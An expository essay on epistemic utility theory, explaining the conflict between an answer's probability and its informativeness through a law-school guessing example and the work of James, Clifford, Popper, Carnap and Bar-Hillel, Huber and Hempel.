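# The tradeoff between truth and informativeness in epistemic utility theory

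## Why is it not enough for an answer to be true?

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of philosophy that applies the mathematics of rational choice to belief. It evaluates holding a belief, or settling on an answer, only by the aims of inquiry, such as being right or finding something out, and not by practical concerns such as money or comfort. The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "epistemic utility" while working on a conflict between those aims that philosophers in the field still study. An answer that is almost certain to be true usually carries little information, because adding information usually makes an answer easier to get wrong.

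*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) illustrates the conflict with Latif, a student who has been accepted by four law schools and has yet to choose. Nobody knows his preferences, but of earlier applicants who had the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). If someone asks where Latif will go and a friend answers "He will go somewhere", she cannot be wrong, but she has told him nothing he didn't already know.

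### Four schools and fifteen answers

A definition of a question helps explain what is wrong with "somewhere". Dorst and Mandelkern use a standard one from the study of language, on which a question is a set of complete answers, exactly one of which is true. The set is called a partition, and each complete answer is called a cell. "Where will Latif go?" has four cells, one for each school. They do not overlap, since he can attend only one school, and they leave no gap, since everyone in the conversation assumes he will accept one of the offers. If he might still turn all four down, the question needs a fifth cell. The cells also depend on what someone has asked. "Will Latif go to Yale?" concerns the same facts but has only two cells.

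A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence in a claim A is usually written P(A). Dorst and Mandelkern suppose that the guesser's credences match the past figures, so P(Yale) = 0.38, P(Harvard) = 0.30, and so on.

An answer need not name a single school. "Yale or Harvard" is a disjunction, a claim that joins alternatives with "or", and it is true if Latif goes to either. Because he cannot go to both, its probability is just the sum 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68. Four cells yield fifteen answers of this sort, from the four single schools up to the one disjunction that lists them all. Dorst and Mandelkern single out four of the fifteen as natural guesses:

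| Answer | Schools left open | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 | 0.38 |
| Yale or Harvard | 2 | 0.68 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 3 | 0.88 |
| Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU | 4 | 1 |

Each is the most probable answer that leaves open that number of schools. ("Yale or Stanford", for instance, reaches only 0.58.) The last lists every school, so it is equivalent to "somewhere". Dorst and Mandelkern grant that it would be strange to say aloud to someone who had asked for a guess, but they count it as a perfectly reasonable state of mind, in which the guesser takes no stance beyond what she is sure of. Philosophers call this suspension of judgment.

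The probabilities in the table rise because the claims become logically weaker, and the same would happen with claims on any subject. "Yale" entails "Yale or Harvard", so if the first claim is true, the second must be too. "Yale or Harvard" does not entail "Yale", which makes "Yale" the logically stronger claim. In a blog post about their paper, Dorst and Mandelkern note that every way for a specific claim to be true is also a way for the broader claim to be true. The broader claim may also be true in other ways, which can only add to its probability. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) calls the corresponding rule for credences "No Drop": if one claim entails another, nobody should be more confident of the first than of the second. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that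 she wrote more than five, whatever they know about her. Karl Popper built his account of the content of scientific theories on this inverse relation between strength and probability.

The rule applies only when one claim entails the other. "Stanford or NYU" leaves open twice as many schools as "Yale" but is less probable (0.32 versus 0.38). So an answer that leaves more schools open is not always more likely to be true, but adding a school to an existing answer never makes it less likely to be true.

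Someone who cared only about being right would keep adding schools to her guess until it included them all, and would treat any other question the same way. Her evidence would make no difference to her answer. A stranger who has seen only the four percentages and a sister who has discussed the offers with Latif for weeks could both say "somewhere", and neither could improve her chance of being right by saying anything else. The guess "Yale" is sensible even though it has a 62% chance of being false, so something other than its probability must help make it sensible.

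### James and Clifford on truth and error

Philosophers usually trace the conflict to the American philosopher and psychologist William James and his quarrel with the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. According to Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, Clifford first gave his essay *The Ethics of Belief* as an address to the Metaphysical Society in 1876. The essay describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old emigrant ship, sends her to sea and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths. He says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he still had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

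Clifford also thought that truth was not enough, but his objection was different from the objection to "somewhere". In his second story, the shipowner's belief is true and informative, but his evidence doesn't support it.

James replied to Clifford in 1896. In Skipper's reconstruction of the reply, in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, James pointed out that inquiry has two aims, to gain true beliefs and to avoid false ones, and that a person can serve one while neglecting the other. Believing everything is the surest way to gain truths but also to collect errors, while believing nothing is the surest way to avoid errors but gains no truths.

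Both policies look absurd when applied to Latif. A person who believes all four complete answers is certain to believe the right one, but she also believes three wrong ones, cannot tell which is which, and holds beliefs that contradict one another. A person who believes none of them makes no mistake but has no view about where Latif will go. To do better, a person must decide how important the chance of believing a truth is compared with the risk of believing an error. James held that reason does not dictate this decision and that people settle it by temperament. He thought Clifford's rule itself reflected such a decision, one that put avoiding error first.

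Neither Clifford nor James recommended the extreme version of his view. Clifford denied that his rule would turn people into universal sceptics. He thought that we often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not yet justify belief, since acting on them is how we get better evidence. He also believed that there is hydrogen in the sun, based on lines in a spectroscope and the assumption that matter there behaves as it does here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* lists James's conditions for believing ahead of the evidence: the hypothesis must be a live possibility for the believer, the issue must be momentous, she must be unable to avoid the choice by doing nothing, and there must be no compelling evidence either way. Where these conditions fail, James was willing to follow the evidence much as Clifford did. Latif's law school is hardly a momentous issue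 for a bystander, so James would not permit her to form a belief about it ahead of the evidence. Epistemic utility theorists have mostly adopted James's two aims without his permission to believe ahead of the evidence.

James's two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error, need some adjustment before they fit the problem of "somewhere". If gaining truth meant only holding as many true beliefs as possible, a person could do it easily by believing that Latif will go to Yale or he won't, that he will go to Harvard or he won't, and so on for every law school in the world. These beliefs are all true, but they don't tell her where he is going. Dorst and Mandelkern therefore read James's first aim as believing substantive truths, ones that narrow down the possibilities. The contrast between the two aims then becomes a contrast between informativeness and accuracy.

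### Choosing an answer as a decision

Decision theory deals with weighing possible gains against possible losses under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when leaving the house. There are two states of the world, rain and no rain, and two actions, taking the umbrella and leaving it behind. A utility function assigns a number to each of the four combinations, according to how much the person values it.

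Suppose she puts being dry with no umbrella to carry at 10, carrying an umbrella for nothing at 8, using it in the rain at 6, and getting soaked at 0. Suppose also that her credence in rain is 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, with each one weighted by the credence in the state that would produce it:

- Take the umbrella: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

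She should take it. If her credence in rain fell to 0.2, the figures would be 7.6 and 8.0 and she should leave it. At 0.3 she is right to take the umbrella even though she thinks it will probably stay dry, because the best choice depends on the stakes as well as the odds. This makes the method attractive for guesses like "Yale", which are probably false but may still be worth making.

Epistemic utility theorists keep this framework and its states of the world, but they replace actions with the beliefs or other attitudes a person might have, and ordinary utility with the purely epistemic value of having them. In Latif's case, the states are the four schools he might go to, and the options are the fifteen answers. Dorst and Mandelkern treat guessing as a decision problem of this kind. They assume for simplicity that the guess doesn't influence the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't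 influence the rain. Their account doesn't require anyone to calculate before guessing. They aim to describe the problem a rational mind solves when it forms a guess, and they leave open what process it uses, conscious or not.

The word "purely" excludes practical interests from the calculation, such as a guesser's bet on Harvard or income from renting out rooms near Yale. It also excludes the drowned passengers and the insurance money in Clifford's story, along with the harm that worried Clifford most, which was that people who believe carelessly make themselves and their neighbours credulous. The remaining question is narrower than the one he and James were arguing about, but more tractable.

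The decision-theoretic principle of dominance forbids an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This principle is too weak to settle whether a more informative answer is worth the greater risk of error. Skipper imagines a Mr. Hazard, who has no evidence whether the number of stars is odd or even but forms an opinion anyway, and a Mrs. Cautious, who faces the toss of a fair coin and prefers to suspend judgment. Most people think Mrs. Cautious has the better policy. But if we assume only that a true belief is better than no belief and a false belief is worse, suspending judgment does not dominate Mr. Hazard's opinion, because his opinion is better if it is true. Skipper proves that dominance, together with minimal assumptions of this kind, fails to rule out belief at fifty-fifty odds. Dominance also fails to decide between "Yale" and "somewhere", since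 "Yale" is the better answer if Latif goes there and the worse one if he goes anywhere else. To choose between them, we need to know how much better and how much worse, as well as how likely each case is.

We already have the credences, so the ranking of the answers depends on the values we give them. If every true answer were equally valuable and every false one equally worthless, the expected values of the four natural answers would be proportional to 0.38, 0.68, 0.88 and 1, and "somewhere" would again rank highest. Expected utility can rank another answer highest only if an answer's value depends on how far it narrows the question down.

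### Vague answers and hedged answers

A speaker who does not want to commit herself to "Yale" can hold back in two ways, which people often fail to distinguish in conversation. She can widen the claim to "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", or she can keep the claim and express doubt, as in "Yale, though I'm only 38% sure."

Widening the claim makes the answer vague, meaning that it leaves many cells of the question open. This is a matter of degree, and "somewhere" is the limit. Philosophers more often use "vague" for words with borderline cases, such as "bald", but "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is vague in the first sense even though it is clear which outcomes would make it true. Adding a statement of doubt makes the answer hedged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats sentences like "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" as reports of a credence, and a numerical hedge works the same way.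 The speaker reports how confident she is and can keep the claim itself as specific as she likes.

Suppose Latif goes to Stanford. The speaker who said "Yale, though I'm only 38% sure" was wrong. Her honest hedge may make us blame her less, but it does not make "Yale" true. The speaker who said "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" was right and expressed no doubt, but she left her listener with three schools to choose from. She raised her claim's probability from 0.38 to 0.88 by giving up information about Latif. The hedging speaker gave up none of that information, took the full risk of being wrong, and also said how confident she was.

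The two can also occur together ("Somewhere on the list, I suppose") or not at all ("Yale"). A speaker who offers no guess and only recites the four percentages is a harder case. If we measured an answer's informativeness only by how many schools it rules out, her reply would be no better than "somewhere", because it rules out none. But a listener who did not know the figures has learned a good deal from her. To give her credit for that, we would have to assess the probabilities she reported, since she has made no claim about which school Latif will choose.

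## How can the content of a claim be measured?

The simplest way to measure how much "Yale" tells us about Latif is to count the schools it rules out. Karl Popper built a general account of content on the same idea in the 1930s. Scientific laws do not come with a short list of possible answers, so he used basic statements, which report a particular observable event at a particular place and time. He called the basic statements that contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and defined the theory's empirical content as the class of all of them. "All metals conduct electricity" has content because a report of a piece of metal that does not conduct would contradict it. A tautology such as "Latif will go to Yale or he won't" is true by logic alone, so it has no potential falsifiers and therefore no content.

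### Popper's argument against high probability

Popper compared four possible laws about orbits. The strongest is that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles. It can be weakened by restricting it to planets or by replacing circles with ellipses, since a circle is a special case of an ellipse. Doing both gives the weakest law, that all planets move in ellipses. Any observation that refutes one of the weaker laws also refutes the strongest, but some observations refute only the strongest. The strongest law therefore has the most content, and for the same reason it is the least probable.

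The probability here is what Popper called logical probability, which a statement has because of its logical form. He warned against confusing it with the probabilities of dice and statistics. Logical probability falls as content rises, so he concluded that scientists cannot be seeking high probability. They want theories that rule out as much as possible, and such theories are improbable. Popper returned to the argument in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963).

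The argument works against the view that probability is the only aim of science. Probability could still be one aim among others, since people often want two things that compete, such as a large house and a low price. Content cannot be the only aim either, because the law that orbits are circles has more content than the law that they are ellipses, but it is false.

Popper relied on testing to expose false theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, he wanted scientists to propose bold hypotheses, test them severely, keep the ones that survive, and put a refuted one aside if an unrefuted competitor is available. On this method, a theory's content makes it worth testing. But a friend who has to guess today where Latif will go cannot run a test first, so she has to weigh content against the chance of error.

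Better evidence would make Latif's sister's choice easier without removing the conflict. Suppose she sees him pay a deposit to Yale, and her credence in "Yale" rises to 0.97. "Somewhere" is still more probable, but only by 0.03, and few people would leave out the name of the school for so small a gain in probability.

Popper's basic way of comparing content leaves many pairs of claims unranked, which limits its use for comparing guesses. Theories have infinitely many potential falsifiers, so he could not simply count them. Instead, one claim has more content than another only if it has all of the other's falsifiers and some further ones. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute "all planets move in circles" but not "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", while a comet on an egg-shaped orbit would refute the second law but not the first. "Yale" and "Stanford or NYU" are also incomparable,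 because each rules out something that the other allows. Popper doubted that logic alone could rank such pairs, and he thought that any single scale for all statements would have to include an arbitrary element from outside logic.

### Content as a number

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, constructed scales for measuring content in very simple artificial languages, where one can list every possible state of the world. Their running example is a census of three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. These six yes-or-no facts give 2⁶ = 64 complete descriptions. A sentence has content because it rules out some of these descriptions. For example, "The first inhabitant is a young male and the second is a young female" rules out 60 and leaves 4.

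To turn content into a number, Carnap and Bar-Hillel assign a probability to each complete description, so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Let M(A) be the total probability of the descriptions that a claim A leaves open. They then define two measures:

- cont(A) = 1 − M(A)
- inf(A) = −log₂ M(A)

Cont is the share of the possibilities that A rules out, weighted by their probabilities. Inf is measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to cutting the possibilities in half. If all 64 descriptions have equal weight, the sentence about the two young inhabitants has M = 4/64. Its cont is then about 0.94, and its inf is 4 bits because it takes four halvings to get from 64 descriptions to 4.

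The same formulas work for Latif if we put the four cells of the question in place of the complete descriptions. With equal cells, each school has an M of 1/4, whatever its popularity with earlier applicants:

| Answer | M | cont = 1 − M | inf = −log₂ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 bits |
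| Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

These figures do not depend on where Latif goes. "Yale" has a content of 0.75 even if he goes to Stanford, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel explicitly separate how much a sentence asserts from whether it is true. Popper's definition did not rank "Yale" against "Stanford or NYU", but on these figures "Yale" has more content, by 0.75 to 0.50. The arbitrary element that Popper expected is the decision to weight the schools equally.

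The two measures always rank claims in the same order, since both rise as M falls, but they add up differently. Suppose one friend reports that Latif will go to Yale or Harvard, and another reports Yale or Stanford. Together the reports entail "Yale". Each report has 1 bit and "Yale" has 2, so the bits add up. The cont values don't. Each report has 0.50, but "Yale" has 0.75 rather than 1, because both reports rule out NYU and that exclusion is counted only once.

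If the friends instead report "not NYU" and "not Stanford", cont is additive and inf is not. Each report has a cont of 0.25, and together they amount to "Yale or Harvard", which has a cont of 0.50. Each has an inf of about 0.415 bits, for a total of 0.83, but "Yale or Harvard" has an inf of 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that cont is additive exactly when two claims have no content in common, and inf exactly when the claims are probabilistically independent. They found both properties intuitively attractive, saw that no single measure could have both, and concluded that "amount of information" covers at least two different ideas.

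Anyone who wants to reward content has to choose between the two measures, and the choice makes a large difference for questions with many cells. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally probable cells. A speaker who narrows her answer from two cells to one raises its cont by only 0.001, from 0.998 to 0.999, but adds a full bit. The last steps towards a precise answer therefore earn almost no reward if content is measured by cont, but as much as any other halving if it is measured in bits.

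### Contradictions and irrelevant additions

Both measures give their highest value to a contradiction. "Latif will go to Yale and he won't" rules out every cell, so its M is 0, its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and remarked that such a sentence "is too informative to be true". Popper also assigned contradictions the highest degree of falsifiability, since any basic statement refutes them. Yet he called a contradictory system uninformative, because every conclusion follows from it, along with its opposite.

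Popper's remark seems closer to what a listener would think, but we don't need to change the measures to accommodate it. A contradiction can't be true, so it earns no credit under a rule that rewards content only when an answer is true. A rule that rewards content whether or not the answer is true must also reward truth enough to outweigh the content of a contradiction. So this difficulty is serious only for someone who wants to maximize content alone.

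Irrelevant additions are harder to deal with. Suppose the friend answers "Yale, and it is cold in London". Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove that adding a claim to another never lowers its content. If the two claims are independent, their combined content is the sum of their contents minus the product. If the claim about London has an M of 1/2, the padded answer has a cont of 0.75 + 0.50 − 0.375 = 0.875, compared with 0.75 for "Yale" alone. "Somewhere, and it is cold in London" scores 0.50, the same as "Yale or Harvard", even though it gives no information about Latif's choice.

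The remedy is to count content relative to the question. "Yale, and it is cold in London" rules out three of the four schools, as "Yale" does, so its content as an answer to "Where will Latif go?" is 0.75. The padded version of "somewhere" rules out no school, so its content is 0. Adding the claim about the weather also raises the risk of error without adding any content. If the friend's credence that it is cold in London is 0.5, and the weather has nothing to do with where Latif goes, then her credence in the whole answer drops from 0.38 to 0.19.

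Under this remedy, the amount of content a claim has depends on the question it answers. "Yale" has a cont of 0.75 as an answer to "Where will Latif go?" but only 0.50 as an answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?", which has two cells. For someone who wants to know about both Latif and the weather, the question has eight cells and the remark about London is no longer padding. This seems right for guesses, because we judge them as answers to questions. It is less helpful for comparing two scientific theories that address different questions.

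### Why content needs its own probability

So far M has differed from the friend's credences P. M gives each school 0.25, while P gives Yale 0.38 and NYU 0.12. Using P for both purposes, with the content of an answer measured as 1 − P, would be simpler, but it would remove the conflict between truth and informativeness when the two aims are combined in a weighted sum. The measure has some appeal because an improbable answer is often surprising, and surprise is a natural sign of information.

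Let q be the weight on content relative to truth, somewhere between 0 and 1. The value of an answer would then be

P + q(1 − P) = q + (1 − q)P.

The right-hand side shows that if q is below 1, the value rises steadily with P, so the most probable answer always scores highest. With q = 0.5, the four natural answers score 0.69, 0.84, 0.94 and 1, and "somewhere" is again the highest. Raising q to 0.9 only brings the scores closer together. At q = 1 every answer scores exactly 1, so the rule cannot choose between them. In *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, the philosopher Franz Huber (2007) makes the same observation about scientific theories. If we add a theory's probability given the evidence to the content we get from that same probability, every theory receives the same total.

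Summing credence and content fails when content is measured as 1 − P, because any loss of content equals the gain in probability. When the friend adds NYU to "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", her credence rises by 0.12 and 1 − P falls by 0.12. If a separate measure M gives every cell equal weight, adding NYU still raises her credence by 0.12 but lowers content by 0.25. Adding Harvard to "Yale" also lowers content by 0.25, but it raises her credence by 0.30, so it makes sense to add Harvard but not NYU. This is why the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose rule weighs credence against content in a sum, uses a separate M.

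Multiplying probability by content does not fix the simpler approach. Suppose that an answer is worth its content if it is true and nothing if it is false. Its expected value is then its probability times its content, which is P(1 − P) for cont and −P log P for inf. Neither expression always favours the most probable answer, but each peaks at a fixed probability. The slope of P(1 − P) is 1 − 2P, which is zero at P = 1/2, so the product is largest at even odds. With natural logarithms, the slope of −P log P is −(log P + 1), which is zero at P = 1/e, or about 0.37. Changing to base 2 rescales the values but does not move the peak.

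Both formulas therefore aim at a fixed level of probability, whatever the question. Applied to Latif, they produce some odd rankings:

| Answer | P | P(1 − P) | −P log₂ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.236 | 0.530 |
| Harvard | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.521 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.378 |
| Stanford or NYU | 0.32 | 0.218 | 0.526 |
| Yale or NYU | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Harvard or Stanford | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

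The first formula ranks "Yale or NYU" and "Harvard or Stanford" joint first among all fifteen answers, although they exclude each other and each combines a more popular school with a less popular one for no apparent reason. It also ranks "Yale or Harvard" equal to "Stanford or NYU", so the two most popular schools do no better than the two least popular. The second formula ranks "Yale" first, but only because its probability, 0.38, happens to be close to 1/e. It also ranks "Stanford or NYU" above "Harvard", even though "Harvard" is nearly as probable and leaves open only one school instead of two.

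Huber describes another failure of this kind. Suppose we gain the content of a hypothesis if it is true, and lose the content of its negation if it is false, because we have missed that content. If content is 1 − P, the hypothesis has content 1 − P and its negation has content P. The expected value is P(1 − P) − (1 − P)P, which is zero for every hypothesis.

All these formulas make content a function of P alone, so a rule that uses them cannot distinguish an answer that is improbable because it is specific from one that is improbable because it names unlikely schools. Using a separate M to measure content restores the distinction, but then we need a way to choose M. Equal weights are natural when the cells are alike, as law schools are. They are harder to defend when someone could easily have divided the question differently, for instance by listing Yale's two admission dates as separate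 cells.

### Huber's account of a good theory

Huber takes M from an earlier state of belief, as the probability a theory had before the evidence came in. In his account of how to assess scientific theories in the light of evidence, a good theory is both true and informative. Since we usually don't know whether a theory is true, we use its plausibility, which he measures as its probability given the evidence and our background knowledge. One of his measures of informativeness is the probability that the theory is false given the background knowledge alone, which equals 1 − M.

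Huber states the conflict between the two values in general terms. When we replace a theory with a logically weaker one, a measure of plausibility must never fall and a measure of informativeness must never rise. Only a constant score could meet both requirements, so no useful score can serve as both measures. We therefore need a third score that depends on the two. Huber places two main conditions on it. The first is that a theory that is more informative than another, however slightly, should score higher if its shortfall in plausibility is small enough. The second is that a theory with maximal content and no plausibility, such as a contradiction, should get the same score as one with maximal plausibility and no content, such as a tautology.

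The simplest score that meets these conditions is the plain sum of plausibility and informativeness. If we subtract 1 to put contradictions and tautologies at zero, the result is

P + (1 − M) − 1 = P − M.

Philosophers of science already used the amount by which evidence raises a theory's probability to measure how strongly the evidence supports the theory. Huber shows that this measure is also a way of trading plausibility against informativeness, and that some disputes about how to measure support are really disputes about how to measure informativeness.

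We can apply the score to Latif by supposing that the friend gave each school a probability of 0.25 before she saw the figures for earlier applicants. "Yale" gets 0.38 − 0.25 = 0.13, "Yale or Harvard" gets 0.18, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" gets 0.13, and "somewhere" gets 0. The highest-scoring answer names only the two schools that the evidence made more probable. "Yale" is also a reasonable guess, but the plain sum has no adjustable weight that would let a bolder guesser prefer it. If we multiply content by a weight q below 1, a contradiction scores q and a tautology scores 1 before the subtraction, which breaks the second condition. Huber allows scores that favour one of the two values, but they need a more complex formula than a weighted sum.

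Huber also measures how informative a theory is about the data in particular, as the probability that the theory is false if the data are false. A scientist who already has the data can strengthen her theory by excluding possibilities in which the data would have been different. She knows that none of those possibilities is actual, so the theory becomes no less plausible. A theory that entails all the data gets the maximum score. One objection is that a bare list of the data also entails the data, so it scores as high as a complete theory that explains them. Huber considers the objection reasonable and allows a mixture of this measure with the one that ignores the data.

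It is sensible to want a theory in physics to be informative about the data, but someone who asks about Latif wants something else. She may already have the figures for past applicants, so a guess helps her only if it rules out schools he might still attend. Assessing such a guess requires a measure of how far a claim goes beyond the evidence. In *Hempel's logic of confirmation*, Huber rejects such measures for assessing theories but grants that they may be adequate in other contexts.

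He also requires that a good score be able to rank some theories above others even when the evidence has refuted them all. He notes that almost every interesting theory in physics has turned out to be false, yet we still believe that physics has made progress. P/M fails this requirement because it gives every refuted theory a score of zero. P − M meets it, but only by ranking refuted theories by their content. It therefore cannot distinguish a nearly true theory from a badly wrong one with the same content. Popper later introduced the idea of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, to make this distinction.

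### Hempel's conditions of confirmation

The conflict between plausibility and informativeness may also explain a puzzle in the early work of Carl Hempel. In 1945 he was looking for the logic of confirmation, the relation between a piece of evidence E and a hypothesis H that it supports. He considered these conditions, among others:

1. Entailment: if E entails H, then E confirms H.
2. Special consequence: if E confirms H, then E confirms everything that H entails.
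3. Special consistency: if E confirms H, then E does not confirm anything incompatible with H.
4. Converse consequence: if E confirms H, then E confirms every stronger hypothesis that entails H.

Each looks plausible by itself. The fourth fits the way scientists treat successful predictions, since an observation that supports a modest regularity seems also to support the deeper theory from which the regularity follows. But Hempel showed that the conditions cannot all hold, because together they would make every piece of evidence confirm every hypothesis. The first and fourth alone have this result. Let E be "Latif liked the library at Yale" and let H be "there is life on Mars". E entails "E or H", so by the first condition E confirms "E or H". H also entails "E or H", so by the fourth condition E confirms H.

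The fourth condition also allows irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which supports Einstein's general theory of relativity. If evidence for a hypothesis also supports every stronger hypothesis, the anomaly supports the claim that general relativity is true and there is life on Mars.

Hempel gave up the fourth condition. Carnap later argued that Hempel had confused two senses of "confirm". In one, evidence raises the hypothesis's probability, and in the other, it makes that probability higher than some threshold. On Carnap's account, Hempel switched from one sense to the other as he went through his list. Huber finds this uncharitable and points out that it doesn't explain the fourth condition, since neither sense satisfies it.

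Huber proposes instead that Hempel's first three conditions describe support for plausible hypotheses and the fourth describes support for informative ones. The first three all hold if "confirms" means "makes more probable than one half". For example, the figures for earlier applicants confirm "Yale or Harvard", because its probability is 0.68. They also confirm every weaker answer that it entails, and they do not confirm the incompatible answer "Stanford or NYU". But they do not confirm the stronger answer "Yale", whose probability is 0.38, so the fourth condition fails. No measure of plausibility satisfies the fourth condition, because a stronger claim can always be less probable. A measure of informativeness should satisfy it, because a claim that entails an informative claim must be at least as informative.

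On Huber's reading, Hempel wanted both kinds of support, realized that one relation could not provide both, and kept plausibility. This is a conjecture about what Hempel had in mind, but his article offers some support for it. He discussed a criterion that links confirmation to successful prediction, and that criterion satisfies the fourth condition.

Huber thinks we can keep both if we stop asking for a relation that satisfies all four conditions. He calls a hypothesis acceptable if it is at least as plausible and at least as informative as its negation, and strictly better in one of these respects. With equal cells, "Yale or Harvard" is acceptable because it is more probable than "Stanford or NYU" and has the same content. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is not, because its negation, "NYU", has more content. "Yale" is not acceptable because its negation is more probable, and the same is true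 of any hypothesis with a probability below one half. That seems too strict for a guess, and even more so for a bold scientific theory. A numerical score can avoid this threshold by letting high content make up for low probability. Hempel used a numerical approach in 1960, when he assessed hypotheses by their expected informativeness.

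## What did Hempel's proposal to weight truth by content lead to?

Hempel proposed his numerical approach in response to a dispute in the 1950s about whether scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Accepting a claim means adding it to what one takes to be true, which goes further than giving it a probability. A friend who accepts "Yale" takes it to be true that Latif will go there, but she can have a credence of 0.38 in "Yale" without taking it to be true. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.

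### Should scientists accept hypotheses?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision is partly an ethical one, because how strong our evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He thought this was true of all science. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

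Hempel (1981), in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, put numbers on a similar case. A firm tests a sample of tablets, and the results give a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe and effective. The utilities are:

| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +200 | −1000 |
| Reject | −60 | +300 |

Accepting the hypothesis has an expected utility of 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1000 = −100. (Hempel's article mistakenly gives −150.) Rejecting it has an expected utility of 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 300 = +30, so the firm should reject the hypothesis even though it is probably true. If a false acceptance had a utility of −100 instead of −1000, as it might with belt buckles, accepting would have an expected utility of +125, and the firm should accept. The probability needed for acceptance is about 0.83 for the tablets and 0.61 for the buckles.

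At Hempel's suggestion, Jeffrey (1956) wrote a reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, in which he agreed that acceptance would require such value judgments but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether a physician will give the vaccine to children or a veterinarian will give it to pet monkeys. A probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to every use would not help, because it would be too strict for the less dangerous ones. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may apply in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Jeffrey therefore proposed that scientists report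 the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is 0.75 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.75. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like science as we know it, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Hempel later added that a scientist must accept some reports of evidence before she can calculate how probable a hypothesis is given those reports.

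The dispute about practical advice has continued. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

### Hempel's measure of epistemic utility

Hempel agreed with Jeffrey that releasing a vaccine is a practical action, and that its consequences cannot settle whether to believe a hypothesis in pure research. He also agreed with Rudner that acceptance involves values, but thought these could be the values of inquiry itself, such as truth and information, rather than moral ones. He had been working on the acceptance of hypotheses since *Inductive inconsistencies* (1960), and he set out his proposal in section 12 of *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962).

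He represented scientific knowledge at a given time by a set K, which contains every statement that scientists then accept. K need not be true, but it has to meet three conditions:

1. Closure: K contains everything that follows logically from its members.
2. Consistency: K contains no contradiction.
3. Total evidence: whether to add a new statement depends on everything relevant in K.

Hempel defended closure by arguing that whatever follows from truths is true. If K were inconsistent, closure would add the negation of every accepted statement to K, and K could no longer guide anyone's expectations.

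Accepting a hypothesis in pure science then means adding it to K, and Hempel proposed that the value of doing so depends on whether the hypothesis is true and on how much it adds to what K already contains. In Latif's case, K includes the assumption that he will accept one of the four offers, so "Yale" adds only that he won't go to Harvard, Stanford or NYU. Its cont, measured over the four schools, is still 0.75.

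Accepting a claim A is worth +cont(A) if A is true and −cont(A) if it is false. Leaving A in suspense is worth 0. The expected value of accepting A is therefore

P(A) × cont(A) − (1 − P(A)) × cont(A) = cont(A)(2P(A) − 1).

Rejecting A means accepting its negation, whose probability is 1 − P(A), so the expected value of rejection is cont(not-A)(1 − 2P(A)). Neither content can be negative, so the signs of the expected values of acceptance and rejection depend only on whether P(A) is above or below 1/2. Someone who maximizes expected epistemic utility will accept A if P(A) is above 1/2 and reject it if P(A) is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, acceptance, rejection and suspension all have an expected value of 0.

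Content was supposed to affect which hypotheses we accept, but it drops out of the rule because Hempel used the same number for the gain from accepting a true claim and the loss from accepting a false one. Making a claim more informative increases the possible gain and loss equally, so it doesn't change how probable the claim must be to be worth accepting. Hempel noticed that this result holds for any measure of content and any way of assigning probabilities.

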